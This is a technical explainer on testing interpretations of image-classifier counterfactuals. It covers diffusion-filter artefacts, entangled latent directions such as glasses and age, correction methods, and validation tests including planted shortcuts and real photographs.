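The images became much more realistic, but the search failed more often. Some of the lost flips probably depended on artefacts, but others may have depended on real features that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark that appears only in its training data. The diffusion model wouldn't have learned to associate the watermark with horses, so the filter would tend to remove it. Grass would probably pass, because photographs of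 horses often include grass, whatever the dataset. The filter is therefore least useful for shortcuts peculiar to one dataset, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal. They suggest generating several counterfactuals with different noise, since a feature missing from one may appear in another. That won't help if the diffusion model never links the feature to the class or can't draw it. A standard GAN had the latter problem in the StylEx tests, where it generated only healthy-looking eyes. LeapFactual can do the opposite and add features that the classifier ignores.

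The filter can still leave the classifier's real weaknesses visible. ResNet-50 labelled a young bald eagle as a kite, and the counterfactual that corrected the label gave the bird a white head, which bald eagles develop only with age. Schrodi and colleagues then collected photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier misclassified 88% of them.

The older method DVCE relies on an adversarially robust helper classifier. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the classifier under study, the images hardly changed, so they mostly showed what the helper responds to. Studying a robust classifier directly avoids this confusion, but *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* notes that such classifiers are often much less accurate. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses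 no helper. It prunes the classifier's gradient and limits the edit to regions that a heatmap marks as important, so the explanation depends on the heatmap instead.

### Learning from artefacts

An artefact can still reveal a real mistake by the classifier, such as giving a probability of 0.99 for "1" to an image with no recognisable digit. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses such mistakes to retrain the classifier. A teacher decides whether each counterfactual has truly changed class or has only changed the classifier's answer, and the method retrains the classifier using the false counterfactuals.

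When an artefact causes part of the rise in confidence, naming the step after its visible change is misleading. In the hair example, the full step raised the "blond" logit by 2.24, but lightening the hair by the same amount without the faint changes would raise it by only 0.45. Calling the whole step "blond hair" would overstate the effect of hair colour about fivefold.

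## When does a direction change more than its name says?

One latent direction often changes several attributes at once, even when every change in the image is visible. This is called entanglement. Suppose a direction that adds glasses raises a classifier's "old" score. The classifier may be responding to the glasses, perhaps because older people wore them more often in its training photographs. That would be a real shortcut, which an audit should find. But the direction may also make the face older, and the classifier may be responding only to that. The link between glasses and age would then exist in the generator, and a report of a glasses shortcut would be false.

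Viewers add to the error because they tend to name the most noticeable change, and glasses are easier to see than slightly deeper wrinkles.

### A confounding example

Suppose classifier A gives age a weight of 2 and glasses a weight of 0. Moving one unit along the generator's "glasses" direction raises glasses by 1 and age by 0.6, so the logit rises by 1.2. For a face with a logit of −0.6, the probability of "old" rises from 0.35 to 0.65, which flips the classification and makes glasses look influential even though their weight is 0.

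Holding age fixed removes the effect. Suppose one unit along the generator's "age" direction raises age by 1 and glasses by 0.3. Moving 0.6 units backwards along it cancels the ageing. Classifier B is the same as A, except that it gives glasses a weight of 1:

| Step | Glasses | Age | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit along "glasses" | +1 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| −0.6 units along "age" | −0.18 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.38 |
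| Both steps | +0.82 | 0 | 0 | +0.82 |

With age fixed, A's confidence doesn't change, but B's still rises. B has a real glasses shortcut, and dividing its rise by the 0.82-unit change in glasses gives the correct weight of 1. Similarly, the sand that Augustin and colleagues added behind the fiddler crab is easier to interpret because their search penalised changes to the crab.

The classifier can also cause a mixed edit. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), when a classifier relies on a spurious cue, the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary mixes correlated attributes, so a single edit can change hair colour, gender and makeup at once. The mixture is a clue to what the classifier learned, but each attribute still needs a separate test.

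### How generators learn correlations

A generator trained on photographs in which glasses go with age will tend to produce them together. Shen and colleagues measured this in a face GAN. In their linear model, if z follows a standard normal distribution, the correlation between two attributes' scores equals the cosine between their directions. The scores of their generated faces came close to this:

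| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and glasses | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A step of 3 along the glasses direction therefore also moves the embedding 1.14 units towards "old", slightly more than one standard deviation for random faces. Shen and colleagues attribute the correlations to the celebrity photographs used for training, in which older men were more likely to wear glasses. But the attribute scores came from a network that was also trained on celebrity photographs, so its errors may account for some of the correlation.

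*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that edits to a smile, eye colour or hair often also change the clothing, background or lighting.

### The tench and the angler

Diffusion models that take a class label have the same problem. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a photograph of a tench, a fish, with an angler in the background. When they changed the image's latent code but kept the label "tench", the angler changed and the fish stayed almost the same. If such a change raised a classifier's "tench" logit, the natural explanation would be that the classifier responds to something about the angler.

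Their method, CLARID, tries to keep the content that defines the class and remove the rest:

1. Run the diffusion model backwards from the photograph to a partly noisy latent x, using the class label.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the model's internal features with respect to x.
3. Find the k perpendicular directions that change the features most, and make them the columns of a matrix V.
4. Remove the parts of x along these directions: x̃ = x − VVᵀx.
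5. Generate an image from x̃ with the same label.

The model receives the label throughout, so Xu and colleagues expect the strongest directions to change features the label doesn't specify, such as the angler. They choose the number of directions, k, separately for each image, stopping where further directions add little to the total squared effect. If the squared effects were 50, 30, 4, 3 and 3, k would be 2.

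The noise level also matters, because the new image hardly differs from the photograph if there is too little noise, and the label no longer controls the result if there is too much. To find the upper limit, the researchers generated images without a label down to a certain noise level and with the label below it. They chose the highest level at which pretrained classifiers still recognised the class about as well as at lower levels.

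Xu and colleagues also used the cleaned images to help train a new classifier. It correctly classified 83.6% of test images with shuffled backgrounds, compared with 81.1% for one trained in the ordinary way. A classifier trained the same way but with images from standard diffusion guidance scored 82.6%, so removing the extra directions accounts for only about one percentage point of the gain.

CLARID sometimes selects a poor noise level or number of directions, which causes artefacts. It isolates what the diffusion model associates with the label, but a separate classifier may still rely on the angler. Comparing that classifier's scores for the photograph and its cleaned version would give some evidence of whether it does, provided that the fish hasn't changed.

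### Checking what else changed

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile classifier by moving along GAN directions for attributes such as youth and heavy makeup. For each attribute, they fitted a boundary between photographs with and without it, balancing the two groups for smiling, so that the direction wouldn't include a smile, and for gender. For a direction d, they measured the average change in the classifier's score:

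S = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

Despite the balancing, the makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the hair. Denton and colleagues point out that a large S can mean that the classifier responds either to the named attribute or to something else that changed.

They inspected the images and found that the mouth looked nearly identical along many directions, even where the classifier's prediction flipped. This suggests that the classifier responds to something other than the smile, but they could have missed a slight change to the mouth. They proposed, as future work, asking people to rate how much each attribute changes along each direction.

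Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did collect such ratings. They used StyleGAN2 to make 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every image on each of eight scales, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake the image looked. Including the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, they collected 520,000 ratings online in about ten hours. They labelled each face's attributes using the ratings rather than the generator's settings. In one case, the generator was set to produce a woman but the raters saw a man.

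The researchers used the faces to test two gender classifiers they had trained. On photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all mattered. The parliament photographs included almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so an effect of short hair could look like an effect of dark skin. The results on the photographs suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the results on the generated faces suggest adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours.

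To separate the attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's errors from all of the rated attributes together:

log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each β estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed, which works only if the attributes vary separately. The hair-length direction often gave men beards as well. If it had always done so, and hair length and beards hadn't varied separately in any other images, the regression couldn't have separated their effects.

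Entanglement can hide an effect as well as create one. Longer hair didn't raise the error rate for men, and the researchers suspect the beards were the reason. A beard makes a face easier to classify as male, which could cancel the effect of the hair.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied a similar approach to systems that judge whether two photographs show the same person. It used 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human annotations.

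### Subtracting one direction from another

To remove an unwanted attribute from a direction n₁, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of n₁ that lies along the unwanted attribute's direction n₂ (both have length 1):

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

The result is at right angles to n₂, so moving along it doesn't change the distance to the second attribute's boundary. In their examples, the original age direction tended to make faces more masculine, and subtracting the gender direction largely prevented this. Subtracting the age and gender directions from the glasses direction let them add glasses without visibly changing age or gender.

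The more two directions overlap, the less remains after subtraction. If their cosine is c, the remaining vector has length √(1 − c²). For age and glasses, whose cosine is 0.38, the length is 0.92. If the cosine were 0.95, the length would be 0.31. The same change in the first attribute would then take a step about three times as long as along the original direction, which would be more likely to distort the face.

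Subtraction can also fail when the directions barely overlap. In StyleGAN's intermediate latent space, the age direction added glasses although it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract and the glasses remained. In the example with classifiers A and B, the size of the correction came from measured changes in the images, and those measurements would have revealed the glasses.

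Subtraction is better suited to testing one named attribute than to simplifying the directions a search finds. If a search on classifier B finds a direction that adds both age and glasses, subtracting the glasses would make the explanation simpler but hide a real shortcut.

### Masking channels

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, set some entries of a direction to zero. They train a small network for each attribute to predict it from the latent embedding, using as few as 30 examples per class. To change age without adding glasses, they:

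1. compute the gradient of the age score with respect to the embedding;
2. compute the gradient of the glasses score;
3. find the 50 to 250 entries with the largest absolute values in the glasses gradient;
4. set those entries of the age gradient to zero;
5. take a step along what remains, and repeat.

Suppose the age gradient is (3, 1, 2) and the glasses gradient is (0, 4, 1). Their dot product is 6, so a step along the age gradient also adds glasses. Masking the second entry leaves (3, 0, 2) and lowers the dot product to 2. Masking the third entry as well brings it to 0, but the age score rises by only 9 per unit of step size, compared with 14 without masking. Choosing how many entries to mask therefore means balancing a smaller side effect against a larger change in age.

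Chen and colleagues compared the method with others on 3,000 faces near the decision boundaries. An edit counted as a success only if the intended label changed and the other three labels didn't:

| Attribute | Channel masking | Fitted boundary | StyleSpace channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 92.5% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| Gender | 69.4% | 58.6% | 8.1% |
| Glasses | 66.3% | 59.5% | 35.1% |
| Age | 61.4% | 56.2% | 0.3% |

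The figures for StyleSpace are very low partly because some edits never changed the intended label, since no single channel controls age. Channel masking did best, but 39% of its age edits failed. A successful edit may also have changed another attribute, but not enough to change that attribute's label.

The same experiments show that a direction's name can stop describing its effect partway along a path. Moving against the glasses direction removes a person's glasses, but if the person isn't wearing any, it generally makes the face look younger. Someone who lowered an age classifier's score this way could wrongly attribute the drop to the absence of glasses.

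### Necessity and sufficiency

A change in the logit doesn't show how often an attribute decides the classifier's answer. Alipour and colleagues measure this with two probabilities. For makeup and the label "attractive":

- **Necessity** applies to faces that have makeup and get the label. It is the probability that they lose the label when the makeup is removed.
- **Sufficiency** applies to faces that have no makeup and don't get the label. It is the probability that they gain the label when makeup is added.

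If a classifier labels 100 faces with makeup attractive and 30 lose the label when the makeup is removed, makeup's necessity is 0.3. If 80 faces without makeup aren't labelled attractive and 48 gain the label when makeup is added, its sufficiency is 0.6. An attribute can score high on one measure and low on the other. Makeup might often be enough for the label but seldom needed, because youth or blond hair can also produce the label.

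Alipour and colleagues first tested the scores on a logistic regression with known weights, using 200 generated faces. The scores were consistent with the weights: makeup and youth had high positive weights, and adding either was the most likely to turn "not attractive" into "attractive". For a neural network trained on the same task, adding makeup, blond hair or youth had high sufficiency, as did reducing baldness or masculine appearance.

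These probabilities can be wrong if an edit changes other attributes, and the network that makes the edits isn't trained to hold those fixed. The calculation also assumes that the attributes are independent. Classifier A, for example, ignores glasses. Suppose the faces without glasses that it doesn't classify as old have logits spread evenly between −3 and 0. The "glasses" direction raises each logit by 1.2, which flips 40% of these faces to "old". Glasses would then get a sufficiency of 0.4, although the true value is 0.

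### Which changes belong to the attribute?

Sometimes a direction should change more than the attribute it is named for. Hair often turns grey with age, so an edit that adds 30 years but keeps the hair dark may not match what "older" means. Some methods use a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. If an arrow runs from age to grey hair, changing a person's age also changes the hair, but not vice versa. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) builds such a graph into a text-to-image diffusion model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used one with a GAN-like generator and found that an attractiveness classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces.

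Suppose a classifier gives age a weight of 2 and grey hair a weight of 1, and each unit of age adds 0.5 units of grey hair. The total effect of age is 2.5, and its direct effect, with grey hair held fixed, is 2. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues likewise note that their regression underestimates an attribute's total effect if it also includes that attribute's consequences.

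The choice of which attributes may change along with the named one can affect conclusions about a classifier. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of faces and filters the results by ten attributes. The filter doesn't reject an image just because the makeup changed, so a classifier that responds only to makeup could seem to respond to sex.

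Sometimes the generator can't produce the combination of features that a test requires. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes an attempt to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in the training data. One method flipped the classifier's answer in 74.8% of cases, but the beards looked pasted on, so artefacts may have caused some of the flips. The other flipped only 1.3% because it mostly left the faces unchanged and added hardly any beards, so its low rate is weak evidence of whether the classifier responds to beards.

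### Attributes nobody measured

People asked to describe a change report only what they notice. In the StylEx study, everyone described the age classifier's top coordinate as "glasses", but their agreement doesn't rule out a fainter change to the skin. Asking about a fixed list of attributes, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, can catch changes that people wouldn't mention on their own. Automatic scoring is cheaper than paying raters, but a glasses detector trained on biased photographs may give older faces higher scores. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human raters partly to avoid this bias.

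Subtraction, masking, regression, and necessity and sufficiency scores only work for attributes that someone has thought to measure. After Balakrishnan and colleagues had collected their ratings, they noticed that turning an image of a dark-skinned man into one of a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings. They hadn't measured earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them. A gender classifier could use earrings to recognise dark-skinned women more easily, which might have hidden part of a real skin-colour bias. The finding that skin colour had a negligible effect is therefore less certain than one would expect from the number of ratings.

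## How can an interpretation be tested?

Nobody can check every attribute that a direction might change, but tests can rule out particular errors. Suppose a latent direction adds glasses to faces and raises a classifier's "old" logit, and a researcher concludes that the classifier treats glasses as a sign of age. The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Test | Error it can rule out |
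|---|---|
| Apply the direction to fresh starting images | The effect was a fluke of the first images |
| Compare it with random directions that change the image as much | Any change of this size raises the logit |
| Use a classifier with scrambled labels or random weights | The search adds glasses whatever the classifier has learned |
| Use a second generator | The effect comes from a quirk of one generator |
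| Train a classifier without the suspected cue | The classifier responds to something else that changed with the glasses |
| Plant a shortcut and look for it | The whole procedure misses shortcuts or reports false ones |
| Photograph people with and without glasses | The effect exists only in generated images |

### Fresh images and matched directions

The rise in the logit is probably inflated on the images used to find the direction, as it is for the top coordinate picked from thousands. The researcher therefore fixes the direction and step length, then applies them to new faces without glasses. The share of faces whose logit rises is worth reporting along with the average, because an average rise of 1 could come from a rise of 10 in one face out of ten and no change in the other nine.

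The researcher can next compare the direction with random directions that change the image by the same amount. For small steps, the researcher can scale a random direction r until rᵀHr equals uᵀHu, where u is the step under test and H is the metric tensor. For larger steps, adjusting the length until the LPIPS distances match is safer. If the glasses direction raises the logit more than each of 200 matched random directions, a 201st random direction would have a 1 in 201 chance of doing the same.

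An adversarial pattern would also pass this test, because searching for a higher logit will usually raise it more than random steps do. Directions for another class, such as "smiling", are again a harder comparison.

A check from *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, can be applied to labelled photographs without a generator. It uses examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is the opposite of what the cue suggests, such as young people with glasses. A classifier that relies on glasses should label these people "old" more often than young people without glasses. Suppose it does so for 30 of 200 people with glasses and 10 of 200 without. The difference is 0.10 and its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 2/200) = 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the people with glasses may also look a little older, so this result is only a reason to test further.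 *UNMASK* likewise uses the check to decide which cues justify the effort of making counterfactuals.

### TCAV's significance test

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, which measures whether a concept such as "striped" raises the logit of a class such as "zebra". Its directions lie in a hidden layer of the classifier, not in a generator:

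1. Collect photographs that show the concept, and a set of random photographs.
2. Record the classifier's activations for both sets, and find the concept's direction by fitting a flat boundary between them.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the dot product of this vector and the gradient of the "zebra" logit.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive dot product.

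Any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect, and halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

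With 500 runs, the test can detect very small effects. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500 = 0.0045. The result is highly significant, although the concept raises the classifier's confidence for only about 52% of the zebra images. The runs also share the same concept photographs. If these are unusually bright, every run's vector will point partly towards brightness, which may be why the scores agree. Using different concept photographs would reveal this.

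Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that one run can give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5. They prove that the variance of the vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs. The variance of the score may not fall in the same way, because if a zebra photograph's true dot product is zero, tiny errors in the vector decide its sign, however large N is. Averaging the score over s separate runs divides its variance by s.

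The same design works for generator directions. A researcher can refit the direction on different samples of faces and record how often each version raises the classifier's logit on new faces. Matched control directions give a better baseline than 0.5, since any change to a face might tend to lower a particular logit.

### A classifier that has learned nothing useful

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested heatmap explanations of classifiers. One control trains a second classifier on the same images with shuffled labels, until it fits more than 95% of those labels. This classifier can only memorise, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap method gives similar heatmaps for both classifiers, they can't explain what the real classifier learned. The other control, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it, gives the network random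 weights or shuffles the trained weights layer by layer.

Only two of the heatmap methods fully passed both checks, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the labels were real or random. In some cases, numerical measures distinguished maps that looked alike, so comparing maps both by eye and numerically is worthwhile.

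With latent directions, the researcher can first score the edited faces with the scrambled classifier, whose "old" logit shouldn't rise consistently. Logits from different classifiers can have different scales, so the researcher should divide each rise by the standard deviation of that classifier's logits on ordinary faces. The researcher can then run a new search on the scrambled classifier. This search will probably still raise the logit, because a memorising classifier has gradients too. But if the new edit also adds glasses, the generator or the search tends to add glasses regardless of what the classifier learned.

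Passing these controls shows that the edit depends on the classifier's training, but the classifier may still be responding to wrinkles that appear with the glasses.

### A second generator and a second classifier

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier, the generator or the search. Its proposed method doesn't use a generator. Another option is to repeat the test with a different type of generator. If glasses raise the logit with both generators, the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them.

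Two generators can share a fault, though, such as ageing a face when they add glasses. The second generator is more useful if glasses and age are unrelated in its training photographs. It must also be able to draw glasses, because otherwise the lack of an effect is not evidence against the interpretation.

A more direct test for ageing uses a second classifier, trained like the first but on photographs chosen so that equal shares of young and old people wear glasses. Suppose the direction raises the original classifier's logit by 1.6 and the new one's by 0.9. The 0.9 probably comes from ageing or other changes that affect both classifiers, and the remaining 0.7 from a link with glasses that only the original learned. Each version needs several training runs, because even classifiers trained on identical data can differ.

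### Planted shortcuts

A procedure may be poor at finding shortcuts even if it passes every test on one classifier. Researchers can measure how well it finds them by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what the procedure should find.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) did this with classifiers for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers linked effusion to the view (the angle of the X-ray) at ten different strengths. They generated counterfactuals with a different view and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. The rate rose from 11% with no planted link to 47% with the strongest. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it did not clearly reveal the shortcut. In an audit of a single classifier, a rate near 11% would therefore not be evidence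 of a shortcut.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut to test whether people draw the right conclusion from an explanation. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues made images of two kinds of animal built from blocks. The kinds differ in leg position, but the researchers also linked each to a colour and a block shape. The classifier was an invertible network that turns an image into a vector z and computes the logit as w·z + b. Adding αw to z therefore raises the logit by exactly α|w|², and running the network backwards produces the new image.

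Because a program drew the animals, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute alone and measure its true effect:

| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Share of the variation in logit changes that the attribute explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the block shape had a more consistent effect on the logit than changing the background, which moved it up or down at random. Judging by flips alone would make the background seem almost as important as shape.

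Participants then judged which attributes were relevant. Those who saw counterfactuals were right 84.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 80.8% for those who saw a plain grid of images sorted by logit. The counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias (82.3% against 59.2%) but misled some about the background (79.0% against 95.8%). The background changed by only 0.045 along the counterfactuals, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour, but 21 people noticed the change and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

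Finding a shortcut is harder for someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a cue in the training images for one class, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes. They counted the shortcut as learned if more than 85% of these images switched to the linked class, and called a classifier normal if fewer than 10% switched for each cue.

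They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The explanations tested were heatmaps, TCAV scores and influential training images. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three. Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible shortcut gave a median of 2. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag in classifiers that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents the more optimistic view that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

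In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. One made it label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. For each trigger, participants saw images that a search method had made to raise the wrong class's score, then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants averaged no more than 50% with any of the nine search methods. A method that changes a generator's latent embedding was among the best. No method revealed triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as by giving it the texture of wood grain.

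The 1,000 participants had a list containing the right answer, and planted triggers tend to be stronger than natural shortcuts, so a real audit could be harder. The study didn't cover the newer diffusion methods, which may do better.

### Real photographs

The most direct test uses real photographs rather than generated images. The researcher photographs the same people with and without the same pair of glasses, keeping their pose and the lighting fixed, and compares the two logits for each person. Repeating this with a headband checks whether any object on the head has the same effect. The test doesn't work for attributes such as age, which the researcher can't change.

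A relatively easy way to test an interpretation is to paste the feature it names into an existing photograph. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues searched BigGAN's latent space for small patches that would make a classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches contained colourful balls, but their effect could have come from a hidden pattern, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has round, coloured lights, into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly".

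An ordinary photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the hidden pattern from the patch, so the result supports the idea that a bee with coloured circles looks like a fly to this classifier. But the researchers tried up to ten pasted photographs for most of their attacks, showed the six most successful results out of 50, and call the test a proof of concept. Pasting also covers part of the picture and adds sharp edges. A stronger test would fix the pasted object in advance, report all 50 results, and compare them with results from pasting a grey traffic light of the same size in the same place.

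### GANalyze's tests on people

When a score is meant to predict human behaviour, researchers can also test a direction on people, as Goetschalckx and colleagues did with their memory game.

Players watched series of 215 images, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key when they recognised a repeat. Sixty were test images, which were repeated after 34 to 139 other images. The rest were fillers or quick repeats used to check whether players were paying attention. The test images came in five versions, with α from −0.2 to 0.2, and no player saw two versions of the same original. This gave 4,740 responses for each value of α.

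The log odds of recognising a repeat rose by 1.92 per unit of α (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.12), or 0.19 per 0.1. Goetschalckx and colleagues' preprint and published paper both give 0.19 per 0.01, which doesn't fit the slope. Over the full range of α, the log odds rose by 0.77. If people recognised 50% of the images at the low end, they would recognise about 68% at the high end.

The versions of an image differed only in α, so the direction caused the improvement. A second experiment makes it unlikely that people remembered some images because they looked fake. Participants tried to tell generated images from real photographs, and their success didn't change significantly with α.

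Goetschalckx and colleagues then examined single features. They fitted one regression for each feature and one for α, and measured the fit by Tjur's D, the average predicted probability for recognised repeats minus the average for missed ones:

| Predictor | Change in log odds | Tjur's D |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.92 | 0.074 |
| Brightness | 0.28 | 0.066 |
| Entropy | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.062 |
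| Centredness | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| Object size | 0.32 | 0.050 |

The features are on a different scale from α, so only the last column can be used to compare them with it. No single feature, including three not shown here, fitted as well as α, which suggests that none fully explains the effect. But entropy fitted better than object size, even though entropy had no significant relation to memory and object size had the largest slope of any feature. Most of the fit must therefore come from something else, probably differences between players or images that the regression also models. The features also tend to change together, so the regressions can't show which one affects memory.

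To isolate object size, the researchers trained a new direction to enlarge the object and ran the memory game again. The slope was 0.11, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.18, and most of the effect came from positive values of α. This slope isn't directly comparable with the memorability direction's 1.92, because α now ran from −0.8 to 0.8. The researchers chose that range to roughly match how much the memorability direction changed object size. Over its full range, the new direction raised the log odds by 0.18, compared with 0.77 for the memorability direction. Object size might therefore account for about a quarter of the memorability direction's effect, if the match is good and the new direction changes nothing else that affects memory.

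The direction trained on aesthetics also made images more memorable, with a slope of 0.72. Some of the memorability effect may come from changes that both directions make, such as brighter colours.

These experiments show that the memorability direction affects people's memory, but not which of its changes to an image is responsible. They also don't show which changes affect MemNet's scores, which may depend on different features. Scoring the enlarged images with MemNet would be a first step toward finding out.

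### A worked protocol

Suppose a search on 50 faces finds a direction that adds glasses and raises the "old" logit by 2.0 on average. Before testing an interpretation of this direction, the researcher writes down the claim, the step length and the result that would count against the claim at each step. Sixt and colleagues likewise registered their hypotheses and main statistical tests before collecting data.

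| Step | Invented result | Claim it supports | Result that would refute that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply the direction to 500 fresh faces without glasses | The logit rises by 1.6 on average, and in 91% of faces | This direction raises the "old" logit | The average rise is close to 0 |
| 2. Try 200 random directions with the same LPIPS | The largest average rise is 0.6 | The effect is unusual for a change of this size | Many random directions do as well |
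| 3. Search on classifiers trained with shuffled labels | The edits don't add glasses | The edit depends on what the classifier learned | The searches add glasses again |
| 4. Ask six people to describe the edits, mixed with control edits | Five mention glasses, but only for the real edits | Glasses are a visible part of the edit | The descriptions disagree, or mention glasses for the control edits too |
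| 5. Cancel the ageing and keep the glasses | The rise falls to 0.7 | Glasses, or something else that still comes with them, raise the logit | The rise falls to 0 |
| 6. Repeat step 5 with a second generator | The rise is 0.6 | The effect doesn't depend on one generator | Glasses appear clearly, but the logit doesn't rise |
| 7. Score the edits from step 5 with classifiers trained on age-balanced glasses | The rise is 0.05 | The classifier learned the link from its training data | The rise stays near 0.7 |
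| 8. Repeat the audit on five classifiers with a planted glasses shortcut and five without | It finds four of the five shortcuts and reports no false ones | The procedure can detect such a shortcut | It reports glasses equally often in both groups |
| 9. Photograph 40 young people with and without glasses | The rise is 0.5 (95% interval 0.2 to 0.8), and a headband has no effect | Glasses raise the logit in real photographs | The interval includes only effects too small to matter |

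Step 4 resembles a study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), in which four people and two AI models described sets of generated images without knowing which method had made them. Agreement in this step supports the name given to a direction but does not show that the direction affects the classifier.

A failed step can lead to a different claim. If the rise disappeared in step 5, the researcher might suspect that the classifier responds to the ageing, but would need new images to test that.

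If every step succeeds, the researcher can report that glasses raise the "old" logit by about 0.5 for young people photographed this way. That would raise the probability from 0.45 to 0.57 for a face with a logit of −0.2, changing its label, but only from 0.05 to 0.08 for a face with a logit of −3. The original search found a rise of 2.0, four times the effect in real photographs.
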